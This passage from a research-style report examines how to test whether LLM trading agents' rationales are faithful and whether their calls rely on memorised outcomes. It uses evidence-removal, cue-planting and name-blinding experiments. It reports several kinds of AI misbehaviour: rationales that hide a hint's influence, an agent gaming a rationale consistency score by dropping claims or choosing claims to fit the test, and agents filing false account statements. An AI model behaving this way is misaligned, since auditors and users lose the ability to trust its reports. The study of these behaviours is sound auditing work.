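2. List the evidence that the rationale cites, such as the growth in revenue.
3. Remove that evidence wherever it appears, or reverse it, and leave the rest alone.
4. Call the model several times on the edited prompt and compare the labels with the original.

A label that depended on the evidence should change when the evidence changes. Reversing the evidence also tests the direction of its effect. If Halden's revenue fell by 4%, an agent that bought because of growth should be less inclined to buy.

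Deleting part of a prompt can leave an odd gap, and the model may react to the gap. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, put an explicit "withheld" marker in place of each block they removed. They also rebuilt any summary that drew on the block, so the information could not leak back in. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) instead replaced six indicators, including the relative strength index, with the same asset's values from an earlier date. Substitution keeps the prompt's length and format, but the substitute has to fit the rest of the text. If the news is changed to report a fall in revenue and the next sentence still calls the results strong, the test measures how the model handles a contradiction.

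Every version of the prompt should also ask for a rationale, because asking for one can affect the choice. When *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models for a one-sentence explanation of their choices between risky options, most chose more like a textbook rational decision-maker.

### How many changes come from the evidence?

Some labels would have changed on a plain re-run anyway. Suppose a tester gets these results:

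| Prompt on the second call | Labels that differ from the first call |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11% |
| Uncited evidence removed | 12% |
| Cited evidence removed | 14% |

Only 3 of the 14 percentage points can be attributed to removing the cited evidence. Even those 3 points may be due to chance, because with 300 decisions the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points.

The middle row is a control for the effect of the edit itself. The control removes a passage of similar length that the rationale did not cite, such as a paragraph on Halden's management. Removing the cited evidence changed the label only 2 percentage points more often than removing the uncited passage. If removing the uncited passage had changed 30% of labels, that would have shown that the rationale omitted something influential.

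Subtracting the unchanged prompt's re-run flip rate is a rough correction. The exact correction, as in the earlier comparison of Monday's and Tuesday's labels, subtracts the average of the two prompts' re-run flip rates, so the tester has to repeat both prompts. Suppose the original prompt returns buy 60% of the time and hold 40%, while the version with the evidence removed returns buy 90% of the time and hold 10%. Two calls on the original disagree 48% of the time, but a call on the original and a call on the edited version disagree only 42% of the time. A tester who repeated only the original would conclude that the evidence had no effect, even though removing it raised the share of buy calls by 30 percentage points.

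A small net flip rate can also come from a sizeable effect, because the earlier formula squares the shift in each label's share. If the model only chooses between buy and hold, a net flip rate of 3 points could mean that the share of buy calls moved by 17 points on every decision, or that the label reversed completely on 3% of decisions and did not change on the rest. Reporting each label's share of calls before and after the edit avoids this ambiguity.

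### Why a faithful rationale can fail the test

Suppose the Halden agent buys if either revenue or the share price is rising, and its rationale cites both. If a tester removes only the revenue figure or only the prices, the agent still buys because of the other. The label changes only when the tester removes both, so each reason fails the test when removed alone, even though the rationale describes the rule correctly.

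Market news contains a lot of such overlap. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) tested a system that combines the influence of many news articles into one prediction. Flipping the median prediction required removing 10 articles, and removing one article flipped only 10.4% of predictions. On such a system, a rationale that named one influential article would usually fail a test that removed only that article.

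The tester can reduce this problem by removing all the cited evidence at once. If the label stays the same, the uncited evidence was enough to produce it, but the cited evidence may have been enough too. A further run with only the cited evidence can check this. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten pieces of evidence have 1,023 combinations.

### Planting a cue

A tester can also add something to the prompt that favours one label, such as a line reporting that a famous investor has sold the share. If the agent switches to sell and its rationale mentions only the relative strength index, the rationale has left out what changed the decision.

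Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 used a hint, they acknowledged it less than half the time.

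Among answers influenced by a hint in *Lie to Me*, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, far higher than in Anthropic's study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the rate depends on the hints and on how the researchers judge the text. A second judging method raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's from 81.0% to 71.9%.

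Cue tests also need a correction for labels that change between repeated calls. Suppose an agent returns sell on 20 of 100 decisions without the cue and on 50 with it. The cue accounts for about 30 of the 50. If the rationales mention the cue in exactly those 30 cases, they are all correct, but dividing by all 50 gives an acknowledgment rate of only 60%. Counting only the labels that switched to sell helps, although some of those would have switched on a re-run without the cue.

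Models may disclose the influence of added evidence more readily than their dependence on evidence already there. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) added and removed evidence given to an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. When they added fabricated evidence, the reasoning left out its influence in only 2.9% of cases. When they removed an article with a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning stayed the same in 23% of cases. Across all removals, the sizes of the changes in the forecast and in the reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22. Perhaps a surprising new claim invites comment, while an article that supports the general picture does not.

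### Cutting the reasoning short

If the model writes its reasoning before the label, a tester can alter the reasoning and check whether the label changes. The tester can cut the saved reasoning off halfway and make the model give its label at once, or change "revenue rose" to "revenue fell" in the middle and let the model continue from there. If the label stays the same after either change as often as it does in a plain re-run, it did not depend on the missing or altered text.

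Sarfati and colleagues made forecasting models answer before writing any reasoning. The answers and confidence levels largely matched those the models gave after full reasoning, which improved accuracy only slightly. So the written reasoning seldom determined the forecast.

Their result doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. A model may use the revenue figure as it processes the prompt, then correctly describe how the figure influenced the label. Cutting the text shows only whether the label depended on the written steps, so the tester still has to edit the evidence to find out whether revenue mattered. Cutting the text is also useless when the label comes before the rationale.

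### The rationale consistency score

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, turn the removal test into a single number. Their agent designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. If it claims that a certain input matters, they remove the input, retrain the model and measure the loss in accuracy. For a design P with a set of claims E, the rationale consistency score is

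RCS = (1 / |E|) Σ_C max(0, Q(P) − Q(P without C))

where Q measures performance, |E| is the number of claims, and "P without C" is a version that contradicts claim C. To apply the score to a trading agent, a tester could let Q be the share of repeated calls that return the original label. He and colleagues define a similar quantity, the fall in the model's score for its chosen action when they withhold the evidence it cited.

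Random variation inflates the score because negative differences count as zero. If a claim has no effect but the measured change is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the claim still scores about 2 points on average. The researchers reduced this problem by setting small changes to zero, but when they ran the same setup twice, the second score was still between 0.61 and 2.71 times the first.

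An agent can also raise its score by making fewer claims. Suppose it makes five claims, and contradicting each of two causes a 10-point drop while contradicting the other three has no effect. The score is the average drop, 4. Deleting the three claims that have no effect raises it to 10 without changing the decision. In the experiments, the agent didn't discover this method when the score was part of its goal, but when told to cut claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of six tasks.

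On a credit-scoring task, when the agent could test claims before submitting them, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the score on fresh data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Part of that fall may come from the scoring rules for small designs. Even so, a high pass rate is weak evidence if the agent could choose its claims to fit the test.

### The closest removal test in trading

He and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to predict the next-day trades of 80 people in a simulated stock market account. They withheld one block of information at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed:

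| Information withheld | Prediction of whether the person trades | Predicted list of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trades | 36.5% | 76.6% |
| Holdings and portfolio changes | 7.0% | 58.6% |
| Seven days of app activity | 4.4% | 56.8% |
| Market conditions | 4.0% | 57.7% |
| Long-term profile | 6.7% | 60.4% |

The paper doesn't report how often these predictions change on a re-run with the same inputs, but the rows can serve as rough controls for one another. Withholding market conditions changed only 4.0% of the predictions about whether a person would trade, so random variation probably changes no more than about 4% of them, and recent trades clearly affected the predictions.

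The lists of shares are harder to interpret. Withholding any of the other four blocks changed 57% to 60% of them, as would be expected if a plain re-run changed nearly as many. In that case, the missing trades would account for only about 20 of the 76.6 points. The blocks also overlap, since changes in a portfolio partly reveal recent trades, so the table may understate how much the model used each kind of information.

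Counting the predictions that change when an input is removed reveals more about a model's reliance on that input than measuring accuracy does. Withholding the holdings changed 7.0% of the predictions about trading but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because some wrong answers became right. *TRACE* (2026), a system that predicts share price movements from a network of linked facts, became less accurate as its developers deleted more of its supporting news. That shows the news was useful, but not how many predictions depended on it.

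The experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna does not fully test whether a trading agent's explanations are faithful. The model was predicting other people's trades, and the table doesn't separate the evidence the model cited in its explanations from the evidence it left out.

### Do labels follow an analyst's rating?

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, ran something close to a cue test on investment ratings. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on individual companies, each about 4,000 tokens long, with the analyst's rating in the first sentence. Nineteen models read each report in three versions: intact, without the first sentence, and with a false rating in that sentence. The models had to answer bullish, neutral or bearish and give a reason.

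| Model | Matches the analyst, rating shown | Matches the analyst, rating removed | Matches the false rating | Minimum shift to the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% | 15 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% | 39 points |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% | none |

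The last column is calculated from the others. Without the rating, GPT-5 matched the analyst 87.4% of the time, so it could have matched a different rating at most 12.6% of the time. When the first sentence contained a false rating, GPT-5 matched that rating 33.5% of the time, at least 20.9 points more. (GPT-5's results for individual sectors imply an average nearer 85% without the rating, which would make the minimum about 18 points.) Hu and Zhao report that models matched the false rating about 30% of the time on average, but their figures for the 19 models average 38%.

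The experiment did not include re-runs on unchanged inputs. That matters less here than in a simple count of flips, because random variation would not consistently favour whichever false rating the researchers inserted. The results are good evidence that one sentence in a long report can change many labels. The effect of the analyst's opinion as a whole may be larger, since removing the first sentence left other opinions in place, such as the analyst's $30 target price in a report on Bank of America.

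Hu and Zhao do not count how many rationales mention the rating, so their study can't show how faithful the rationales were. In the one example they print, Llama 3 labeled Bank of America bullish when the report began with a buy rating, and neutral when that sentence was missing. The bullish rationale cited solid long-term fundamentals, but it ended with a note that the rating was bullish "because the analyst believes" in the company's long-term prospects, which partly acknowledges the buy rating. The example has only one answer for each version, so the label might also have changed if the same report had been run again.

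An agent may be right to follow an analyst, since a professional's opinion can be relevant evidence. But its rationale is misleading if it presents the label as the agent's own reading of the company's results. The prompt also asked for the label before the rationale, so the rationale can't have produced the label. A follow-up could use the same reports, select the labels that changed to match the false rating, and count how many of their rationales mention that rating.

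### What the rationales in LiveTradeBench mention

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The agents divided simulated money among US shares and, separately, among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events. Another language model marked whether each rationale mentioned news, past prices or the agent's current holdings. The rationales mentioned news most often, followed by past prices.

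These counts show what the agents wrote about, but not what their decisions depended on. A researcher would also need to measure how much each kind of information affected the decisions, as *Walk the Talk?* (2025) did with medical questions. In one case, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on Claude's answers, but its explanations often omitted both and always mentioned the physical examination findings, which had very little effect. Similarly, a trading agent could mention news in every rationale and still choose its positions almost entirely from prices.

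LiveTradeBench also tested whether the agents were merely guessing, by recalculating each agent's returns as if its positions were those it had held 1 to 16 days earlier. It reports that longer delays generally reduced returns, by about 2% on Polymarket, although a two-day delay slightly improved returns on shares. These results can suggest that up-to-date positions were worth more than old ones, but not which information the agents used to choose them. An agent that relied entirely on news would lose nothing from a delay if the news didn't help to predict prices.

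The calculation may also explain part of the fall in share returns. In the published formula, a delay of k days drops k days from each end of the 50-day test, so a 16-day delay leaves only 18 days. All 21 models made money on shares, with an average gain of about 3.6% over the 50 days. At an even pace, they would have earned about 1.3% in 18 days, so returns would fall by more than 2 points even if timing made no difference. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and a shorter period would tend to reduce their losses, so the decline there is better evidence that timing mattered.

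### Optimistic reasons and falling forecasts

In del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, a rationale appears to contradict the number beside it. Groups of six GPT-3.5 agents forecast the next price in a simulated market for 50 rounds, giving their reasoning before each forecast. The price depended on the average forecast:

price = (20 / 21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

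High forecasts therefore pushed the price up, and in one market they produced a bubble. In round 39, one agent wrote that it saw a continuing upward trend and expected the price to rise further. But its forecast was €2.50 lower than its previous one, which by itself lowered the market price by about €0.40. The price stopped rising. Around round 41, the agents still gave mostly optimistic reasons while lowering their forecasts.

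The researchers attribute the mismatch to noise, since they ran the model at a temperature of 1.0. This is plausible, and it would mean that reasoning written before a number doesn't always determine the number. They could have checked by repeating the round-39 call many times. If most repeats had given a higher forecast, the €2.50 cut would have been a chance draw.

The agent also may not have contradicted itself. It wrote that the market price would rise, so its forecast should be compared with the latest market price. A forecast can be lower than the agent's previous one and still be above the latest price, as another agent's was a round earlier. The case also comes from a single episode, which the researchers chose because the bubble burst there, and from a model they used in early 2024. It illustrates how a rationale and a decision can conflict, but it can't be used to estimate how often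 this happens with current agents.

### Are rationales still useful as audit records?

A rationale can be useful to an auditor even if it doesn't give the real reason for the trade, because it contains claims the auditor can check. In AStockArena, for example, the judges could find false statements about the agents' accounts only because the agents had filed reports. An auditor can also see when an agent gives reasons to buy but places an order to sell.

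Rationales don't always show why an agent traded. Suppose a false analyst note changed 100 trades by a broker's agent, and the broker searches the rationales for mentions of the note. At the average acknowledgment rate in *Lie to Me*, the search would find about 70 of those trades, or about 40 at the rate of the model that acknowledged hints least often. It would also find trades that the agent would have made without the note, even though their rationales mention it. These rates come from hints in general questions, so the rates for trading could be higher or lower.

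*Can News Predict the Market?* generated five explanations for each of 30 predictions. The five versions were nearly identical in content, and an automatic check found no invented facts in any of the 150 explanations. However, an explanation can pass both tests and still omit the same influential article every time.

Building removal tests into the system may help. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that reviews alerts for possible money laundering and checks how its conclusion would change if the evidence were different. With these checks, its score for properly updating its explanation when important evidence was removed rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The score was still well short of 1, and the system did not make trades.

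For the broker with the false note, the saved prompts would be more useful than the rationales. An auditor could run the same model several times on each prompt, with and without the note, and estimate how many trades the note changed. This works only if the broker kept everything the agent read and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

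## How much of a trading call comes from memory of past prices and news?

A model can sometimes predict a share's direction from memory alone. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker symbol, its sector and the timing of an earnings announcement. The model correctly predicted whether the share would beat the S&P 500 for 57.9% of 598 announcements. The trading agents in the same test also had news to read, but none was correct more than 54.5% of the time.

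### How a remembered outcome becomes a label

Suppose a tester runs the Halden Tools prompt, dated March 2024, on a model whose training text runs into 2026. A week after that date, a competitor offered to buy Halden, and Halden's shares jumped 30%. The training text contains many articles about the offer, so the name and date raise the model's score for "buy". The model then writes a rationale from the prompt, citing 4% revenue growth and four consecutive days of higher closing prices.

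A model may return buy on every run, cite only true facts and make a profit in the backtest. Its explanation is still false if it would have returned hold without its memory of past prices and news. Removing the revenue figure, as in the tests described earlier, could show that the label didn't depend on that figure, but not that the label came from memory.

Glasserman and Lin (2023) describe a possible case of memory affecting a model's call in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. GPT-3.5 classified a headline about Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan for $160 billion as bad news for Allergan's share price, citing debt and integration problems, which usually burden the buyer. When the researchers replaced Allergan's name with a meaningless word, the model classified the same headline as good news. The deal collapsed six months later and Allergan's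 share fell 15%, so the model may have associated the name with that failure. A next-day trade based on the bad-news call would have lost money, because the share first rose 6%.

### What models remember

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested recall directly by asking a version of GPT-4o for past prices and economic figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. The model's training text ended in October 2023, its training cutoff.

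| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, share correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Month-end share price, largest fifth of companies, average error | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| Month-end share price, smallest fifth, average error | 24.7% | 97.8% |

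The model's recall was better for large companies and recent years. For the largest companies, the average error fell to 3.2% in the decade before the cutoff, and the model got the direction of the monthly price change right 79.5% of the time. Backtests on large companies in the years just before the cutoff are therefore especially prone to leakage.

Accurate price levels alone don't prove recall if the prompt contains recent prices. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave the model the index's previous two closes, its average error was small both before and after the cutoff (0.50% and 0.64%). This is because the index seldom moves far in a day. But the model got the direction right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff, compared with 54.4% after it.

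The researchers also argue that a backtest inside the training period can't measure forecasting skill. Let θ stand for the model as it exists, and θ_t for the same model trained only on text up to the decision date. Leakage changes the label for a prompt x when

label(x; θ) ≠ label(x; θ_t)

Nobody has the second model, so a correct call could come from skill or recall. A wrong call is ambiguous too, as the Allergan case shows. The proof covers what a tester can learn from the model's outputs without further assumptions. Comparing results before and after the training cutoff, or with and without the company's name, can still make one explanation much more likely.

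### Trading before earnings announcements

Wang made both comparisons. His main test covers 598 earnings announcements by 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agent decides at the close two trading days before the reaction day, when the market responds to the results. It can buy, bet on a fall or stay out, and chooses a position size between 0 and 1. The order fills at the next morning's opening price, and the position closes at the end of the reaction day.

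The score is the share's return minus the S&P 500's, less trading costs. If the share gains 3% while the index gains 1%, a full-size purchase scores 2%, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), before costs. Opening and closing the position cost 5 basis points each.

The agent comes in five variants:

- **V0** reads the recent headlines and decides in one call.
- **V1** first summarises what the market expects, using headlines, prices and the previous report, and then decides from the summary.
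- **V2** adds a summary of how similar companies' results and shares have done.
- **V3** adds data on short selling, which is betting on a fall.
- **V4** adds company insiders' own share trades.

One model made all the calls in each variant. Every agent decided once with the company's name and the dates, and once with a blinded input. The blinded input replaced the company's name with an alias, masked people, products and dates in the headlines, and rescaled prices to start at 100. A scan of 4,830 blinded prompts found no remaining ticker, company name or date.

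Four simple baselines traded on the same announcements:

| Baseline | Trades | Accuracy | Net return (basis points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy | 598 | – | +18.1 | 0.86 |
| Follow the share's 20-day trend | 598 | – | +6.3 | 0.33 |
| Follow similar companies' reactions | 523 | – | +5.8 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression on the numerical inputs | 598 | 53.8% | +22.1 | 1.11 |

The agents' results appear below as named / blinded.

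| Agent | Trades | Accuracy | Net return (basis points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna V0 | 91 / 96 | 53.3% / 51.5% | +4.2 / +0.9 | 3.10 / 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna V2 | 270 / 254 | 53.7% / 51.3% | +5.4 / +0.3 | 1.64 / 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna V3 | 257 / 252 | 53.8% / 51.5% | +5.7 / +1.6 | 2.09 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna V4 | 238 / 223 | 53.3% / 50.3% | +5.3 / −0.9 | 2.21 / −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash V0 | 284 / 329 | 54.5% / 51.8% | +19.7 / +10.3 | 2.79 / 1.34 |
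| Gemini 3.5 Flash V1 | 300 / 355 | 49.7% / 47.3% | +5.1 / −7.4 | 0.70 / −0.95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash V2 | 362 / 429 | 52.0% / 51.8% | +12.6 / −2.7 | 1.74 / −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash V3 | 384 / 456 | 54.2% / 51.7% | +16.2 / −1.2 | 2.06 / −0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 V0 | 161 / 175 | 49.5% / 48.0% | +7.8 / +5.4 | 1.36 / 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 V2 | 220 / 221 | 53.7% / 49.7% | +14.8 / +9.7 | 2.50 / 1.90 |
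| Claude Haiku 4.5 V3 | 254 / 238 | 51.7% / 49.3% | +9.7 / +8.8 | 1.65 / 1.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B V0 | 596 / 594 | 53.3% / 52.8% | +12.4 / +11.3 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B V2 | 591 / 589 | 54.5% / 53.5% | +14.2 / +11.4 | 1.08 / 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B V3 | 597 / 595 | 54.2% / 53.8% | +13.7 / +10.9 | 1.19 / 0.90 |

Net return is the average per announcement, counting announcements without a trade as zero. GPT-5.6 Luna's named V0 earned 4.2 basis points per announcement but traded on only 91 of the 598, so it earned about 28 basis points per trade. Its blinded version earned about 6 per trade.

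The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance from one sample to another. If the true average were zero, a value above 2 or below −2 would occur about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna's named V0 has the highest t-statistic in the table despite its small return, because it made no trade on most announcements, which kept its results steady.

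The named version earned more than the blinded one in all 14 rows. The t-statistic is above 2 for six named versions and no blinded ones. But the rows aren't independent, because they cover the same announcements and V1 to V4 share their early steps.

None of the main comparisons showed a V3 agent beating a baseline once Wang corrected for the number of comparisons. The agents mostly bought, much like the "always buy" rule. Wang also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 49 recent announcements, where its named V3 agent lost 29.7 basis points per announcement (t = −1.58).

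### Was the advantage memory?

The memory probe, the ticker-and-date test, asks for the same decision as the agents make but withholds all news and prices. GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. If the model knew the outcome for a share m of the announcements and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

m + (1 − m) / 2

An accuracy of 59.2% corresponds to m of about 18%. Vague memories spread over more announcements could produce the same figure.

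The fall in accuracy after the cutoff could be due to chance. Only 137 announcements came after it, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +15 percentage points. The probe's trades differ more clearly, since the model traded on 173 of the 461 earlier announcements and on none of the later ones. The earlier trades earned 18.5 basis points per announcement (t = 3.47).

A fall in an agent's returns after the cutoff is also weak evidence of memory, because the market changed. Most of the agents' trades were purchases, and always buying earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 but lost 32.6 in 2026. Comparing named and blinded runs on the same announcements largely removes this problem. The table shows how much more the named runs earned than the blinded ones, in basis points per announcement, after adjusting for exposure to the overall market and three other common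 sources of return. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Agent | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna V0 | +2.7 (−1.2 to +6.8) | +3.7 (−4.9 to +13.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna V3 | +1.8 (−4.1 to +7.5) | +6.1 (−8.1 to +22.7) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash V0 | +7.2 (+0.3 to +14.2) | +12.4 (+3.4 to +24.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash V3 | +30.3 (+16.5 to +46.2) | −22.0 (−44.9 to +0.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 V3 | +3.1 (−7.5 to +14.1) | −2.7 (−28.2 to +21.5) |
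| Llama 3.2 3B V3 | +5.8 (−0.3 to +12.9) | +5.7 (−2.2 to +14.3) |

Gemini's V3 is the clearest case of memory. Names helped it greatly on announcements that its training text could cover, but not on later ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's V0 doesn't show this pattern, so the gap between its 4.2 basis points with names and 0.9 without is not good evidence of memory. The probe shows that GPT-5.6 Luna could recall something about past announcements, but not that its trading agent used what it recalled.

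The paper's title is therefore too strong. Names also helped Gemini's V0 after the cutoff, when it couldn't have remembered the outcome. That advantage shrank to 1.6 basis points on the newest announcements, from July 2026 on, and its interval included zero. Each model ran only once, so some of the gap between any named and blinded pair is variation between runs.

Wang collected a reason of up to 25 words with each decision but did not analyse the reasons, so the study can't show how often a stated reason hid the model's reliance on a remembered outcome.

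### Buying after bad news

Wang's second test covers 409 days on which a share fell at least 3% after bad news. The agent decides at that day's close and holds any purchase for 20 trading days. The table shows the agents that made a single call, with results again given as named / blinded. Returns are relative to the average of the 56 shares, before costs.

| Agent | Falls on which it bought | Average return over 20 days |
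|---|---|---|
| Buy after every fall | 409 | +0.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84 / 46 | −0.56% / −0.43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 116 / 86 | +1.88% / −0.62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 / 62 | +1.21% / −0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57 / 39 | +2.16% / +2.35% |

Gemini is the only model whose gap between the named and blinded versions, 2.5 percentage points, has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Its gap was 2.2 points in 2020, 3.9 in 2022 and 0.5 in 2026, and the blinded version was slightly ahead on the falls from July 2026 on. Memory would produce this pattern, but the last comparison includes only 16 named and 14 blinded purchases.

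Agents that made four calls show a different pattern. Claude Haiku picked better purchases when it was given company names, by 0.7 points before its training cutoff and by 2.4 points after it. Wang suggests that a name may help because it identifies the kind of company that has fallen, even if the model has no information about what happened next.

### Is a company's name legitimate information?

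A human analyst knows what Halden makes, who its rivals are and whether its forecasts tend to be cautious. A live agent would also see the company's name, so a blinded test measures a somewhat different agent from the one a customer would use. On this view, the advantage that names gave Gemini's V0 after the cutoff came from legitimate knowledge, and a blinded backtest would understate the agent's skill.

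But general knowledge can also mislead a model, which Glasserman and Lin call the distraction effect. They had GPT-3.5 label headlines as good, bad or uncertain news, then bought shares on good news and bet against them on bad news. For S&P 500 companies during the training period, the strategy earned an average of 10.7 basis points a day with company names in the headlines and 13.8 with the names removed. After the cutoff, it earned 6.1 with names and 12.2 without, a difference that was borderline significant. In a broader set of companies, the strategy did better with names after the cutoff, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

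In their data, removing identifying details from headlines about S&P 500 companies changed the label in about 13% of cases before the cutoff and 10% after it. Memory of what happened next can't explain the changes after the cutoff, so most of the changes probably have another cause. Nearly all of them were to or from "uncertain". Outright reversals, as in the Allergan case, occurred in about 0.3% of cases before the cutoff.

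A model keeps some of its predictive power after its training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) scores how strongly a model recalls an outcome when the prompt contains no news. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average score fell to about zero in the year after the cutoff. According to a discussant's slides (ABFER, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, 2026), forecasts of share returns worked better where recall was stronger. After the cutoff, that link was no longer significant, but the forecasts could still predict outcomes.

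A trading agent can fairly use only knowledge from before the decision date. An asset's name can prompt the model to recall knowledge from both before and after that date, so a gap between named and blinded results inside the training period doesn't show how much of it comes from later knowledge.

### Can blinding hide the company?

A blinded input works only if the model can't identify the company from what remains. If the Halden prompt still includes revenue of exactly $310 million, up 4%, those figures may identify the company as reliably as its name would. Rescaling the figures removes that clue but also hides the company's size, which may matter to the decision.

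An LLM can identify a company even from text without figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year, perhaps because the text mentioned design centers, a retail division and a change in tax law. Across all the masked calls, it identified 66% of the large companies and 31% of the small ones.

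To recall what happened after a particular call, the model has to identify both the company and the date. It was much worse at the date. It recognised the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, but gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. For the masked Meta and Microsoft calls, it was probably more able to use general knowledge than to remember a specific outcome.

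Blinding works better on short news items. The University of Chile's abstract of a talk by William Mullins describes a method that masks and rewrites an article until a separate model can no longer identify the company. In a sample of over 500,000 articles, models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, the original and rewritten articles had the same sentiment more than 90% of the time, so the rewriting preserved most of the useful content.

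Lopez-Lira and colleagues found slightly more leakage in single masked headlines. GPT-4o named the right company for 7.5% of headlines about the largest companies, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. But always guessing the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the model may have recognised very little. Memory may still affect a trading call when the model can't name the company, because it may associate falling prices and travel bans with the spring of 2020.

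### Is testing after the cutoff enough?

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training text ended, so testing on later dates removes this kind of leakage, but it leaves a short sample. Wang had 75 announcements from after every model's cutoff, so an agent needed an accuracy above 62.7% for a statistically significant result. On those announcements, always buying lost 61.2 basis points on average, and one of 34 agent versions had a t-statistic above 2, about what chance would produce.

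An 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55% requires about 780 announcements. At four a year from each of 56 companies, collecting them would take about three and a half years, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Adding companies helps less than proportionally, because many shares react to the same market events. A test of only a few months would also cover only one kind of market.

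*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) notes that the cutoff dates developers publish are usually approximate. Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff makes the test safer but shortens the sample further.

### Can a model be told to forget?

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore later knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. When this limit appeared only in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, GPT-4o correctly said whether growth was above 2.5% in 98% of the post-2010 quarters it answered. Its accuracy after its real cutoff was 40%, though on only six quarters.

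Moving the instruction to the user's message made a large difference. The model then refused to answer for 32 of the 50 later quarters, and its accuracy on the rest was 67%. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the instruction blocked the memory or the model recalled the figure and gave a different one.

Wang's system prompt similarly told agents not to use anything they might remember about later events, and the memory probe used the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna still called 59.2% of directions correctly before its cutoff, and names still gave Gemini's V3 its large advantage. A rationale that cites only headlines doesn't show that a model obeyed, because it could have written the same text while relying on memory.

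Newer methods try to suppress the memory while the model generates its answer. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, search for a prompt that brings out what a model remembers and use it to counteract that memory during a backtest. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's token scores with two small models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. Neither method retrains the large model. But a tester who sees only the final labels still can't tell whether any memory remains, and customers of a commercial model may not have access to the token scores that such adjustments require.

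## Do voting, several agents or written trading rules make the calls more reliable?

Voting makes a label more repeatable when the model is already much more likely to choose it than the others, but does little when two labels are almost equally likely. If the model writes a trading rule as a program and the same program then runs every day, the labels are fully repeatable and the code shows exactly what produced them. The evidence for teams of agents is weaker, because most published tests measure profit and few repeat a run. None of these methods reliably stops an agent from acting on false news.

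### What a vote of five changes

In majority voting, the agent calls the model several times with the same prompt and acts on the most common label. Suppose the model is choosing between two labels and returns its usual one with probability p. With an odd number of independent calls n, the vote returns the usual label with probability

Σ_{k > n/2} [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where k is the number of calls that return it. The table applies the formula to five calls.

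| Chance that one call returns the usual label | Chance that a vote of five does | Two single calls disagree | Two votes of five disagree |
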